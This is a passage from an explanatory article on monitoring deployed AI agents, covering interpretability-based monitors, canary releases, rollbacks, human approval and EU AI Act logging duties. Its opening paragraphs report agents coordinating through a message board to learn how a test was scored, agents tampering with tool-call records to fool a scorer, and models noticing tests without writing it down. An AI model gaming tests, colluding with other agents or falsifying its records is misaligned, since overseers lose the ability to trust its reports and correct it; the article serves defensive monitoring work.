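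OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the records showed that about 1,200 of them had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. An engineer reading one transcript would have seen only one agent misbehaving. Wijk and colleagues had to match messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them to see that the agents were acting together. A monitor that scores each run separately has the same weakness, so a company running many agents also needs checks across runs, such as a count of how many agents are writing to the same place.

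In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had tampered with a tool call so that the record didn't match what happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out more skillful tampering. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They did little to disguise their written reasoning, which often stated their intentions openly. Tampered records are another reason for the shop to check refunds against the payment company's own data.

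Reading all this cost about $400,000 in model usage, or roughly $300 per transcript, though part of that was spent on the message board. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These analysis agents made errors that took time to discover, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately deceived them. They also say people couldn't have covered so much material in the time without AI.

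### Reading a model's internal activity

Henry mainly complains that the investigators had to rely on what the agents wrote, since nobody appears to have examined the main model's internal activity. This may become a bigger problem, because a monitor that reads only text will miss more as models do more of their work without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the Anthropic team that studies models' internal activity now prioritizes monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

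The alternative is to read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words. A second copy gets only the words and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

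activation → description → rebuilt activation

Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Numbers are harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out important information, so the descriptions become more informative over time. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's activity indicated that it took a situation for a test, although it never wrote this. A team could use such a finding to discount a suspiciously high eval score.

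The training does not directly reward true descriptions. A description could contain a false detail and still help to rebuild the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, which is practical in an investigation but much harder with millions of live runs.

Anthropic nevertheless runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defense. A simpler option is a probe trained to recognize one kind of behavior. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat, and that probes can detect it in real time. As with any other monitor, false alarms can still outnumber real detections when cheating is rare.

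If the shop rents its model, it has to rely on the provider for this kind of monitoring. The provider doesn't have the shop's payment records, so the shop still has to check those itself.

### Limiting the damage

The usual objection to live monitoring is that it acts only after the harm, and Anthropic concedes that problems reach users before the team knows about them. If a shop can't recover a payment, an alert five minutes later is too late. But a team can limit how many customers a fault reaches and which actions an agent can take on its own.

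The standard way to limit how many customers a faulty version reaches is a staged release, also called a canary release. Datadog describes sending a small share of traffic to the new version and stopping automatically if measurements show a problem. Suppose a new version of the refund agent sends false confirmations in 2% of conversations. A full release would mislead about 100 customers a day. With 1% of the traffic, the new version gets 50 conversations a day and misleads one customer a day on average. The chance that the fault occurs at least once on the first day is 64%.

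The automatic stop helps only if the team measures the right thing. Datadog's release tool, according to an announcement in APMdigest, uses signals of service health to trigger rollbacks. A false confirmation wouldn't affect those signals, so the shop would have to add its own check, which compares messages with payments, to the rule that stops the release. A small release is also a poor way to find rare faults. At 50 conversations a day, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would take 200 days to appear on average.

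Datadog's Online Experiments feature, which InfoQ reported on in November 2026, can save a team from building its own system for comparing versions on live traffic. But it can't reduce the traffic a comparison needs, which was thousands of customers per version in the shop's A/B test.

Once a team finds a fault, it can roll back to the previous version. For an agent, that means restoring the model, prompt, harness and policy documents together. Restoring the old prompt while leaving a new returns policy in place could produce a combination that nobody has tested. The team also has to know which change to reverse, and finding it took Anthropic more than a week for one of the Claude Code bugs. A rollback also doesn't recover money or unsend messages. The shop should record the agent's version in every trace, so it can find each customer the faulty version dealt with and put things right.

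Approval steps are for actions that a rollback can't undo. The shop already requires a person to approve refunds above $100. At 100 requests a day and two minutes each, reviewing them takes more than three hours a day. Lowering the limit to $20 might multiply that work several times and make each review worse, because someone who has approved 200 good requests in a row may stop reading them. The shop can measure this by occasionally adding a request that should be rejected, with the payment disabled, and checking whether the reviewer catches it.

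### What EU law will require

Live monitoring will soon be a legal duty for some agents. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) and the organizations that use the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

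Providers also need a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Organizations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents to the provider. The provider must then inform the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident and sooner in the most serious cases.

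The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since ordinary customer service isn't on the list. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants would be high-risk. The Act doesn't set a sampling rate or a minimum recall for monitoring, so the provider of that agent would still have to decide how many runs to check and how many missed failures to accept.
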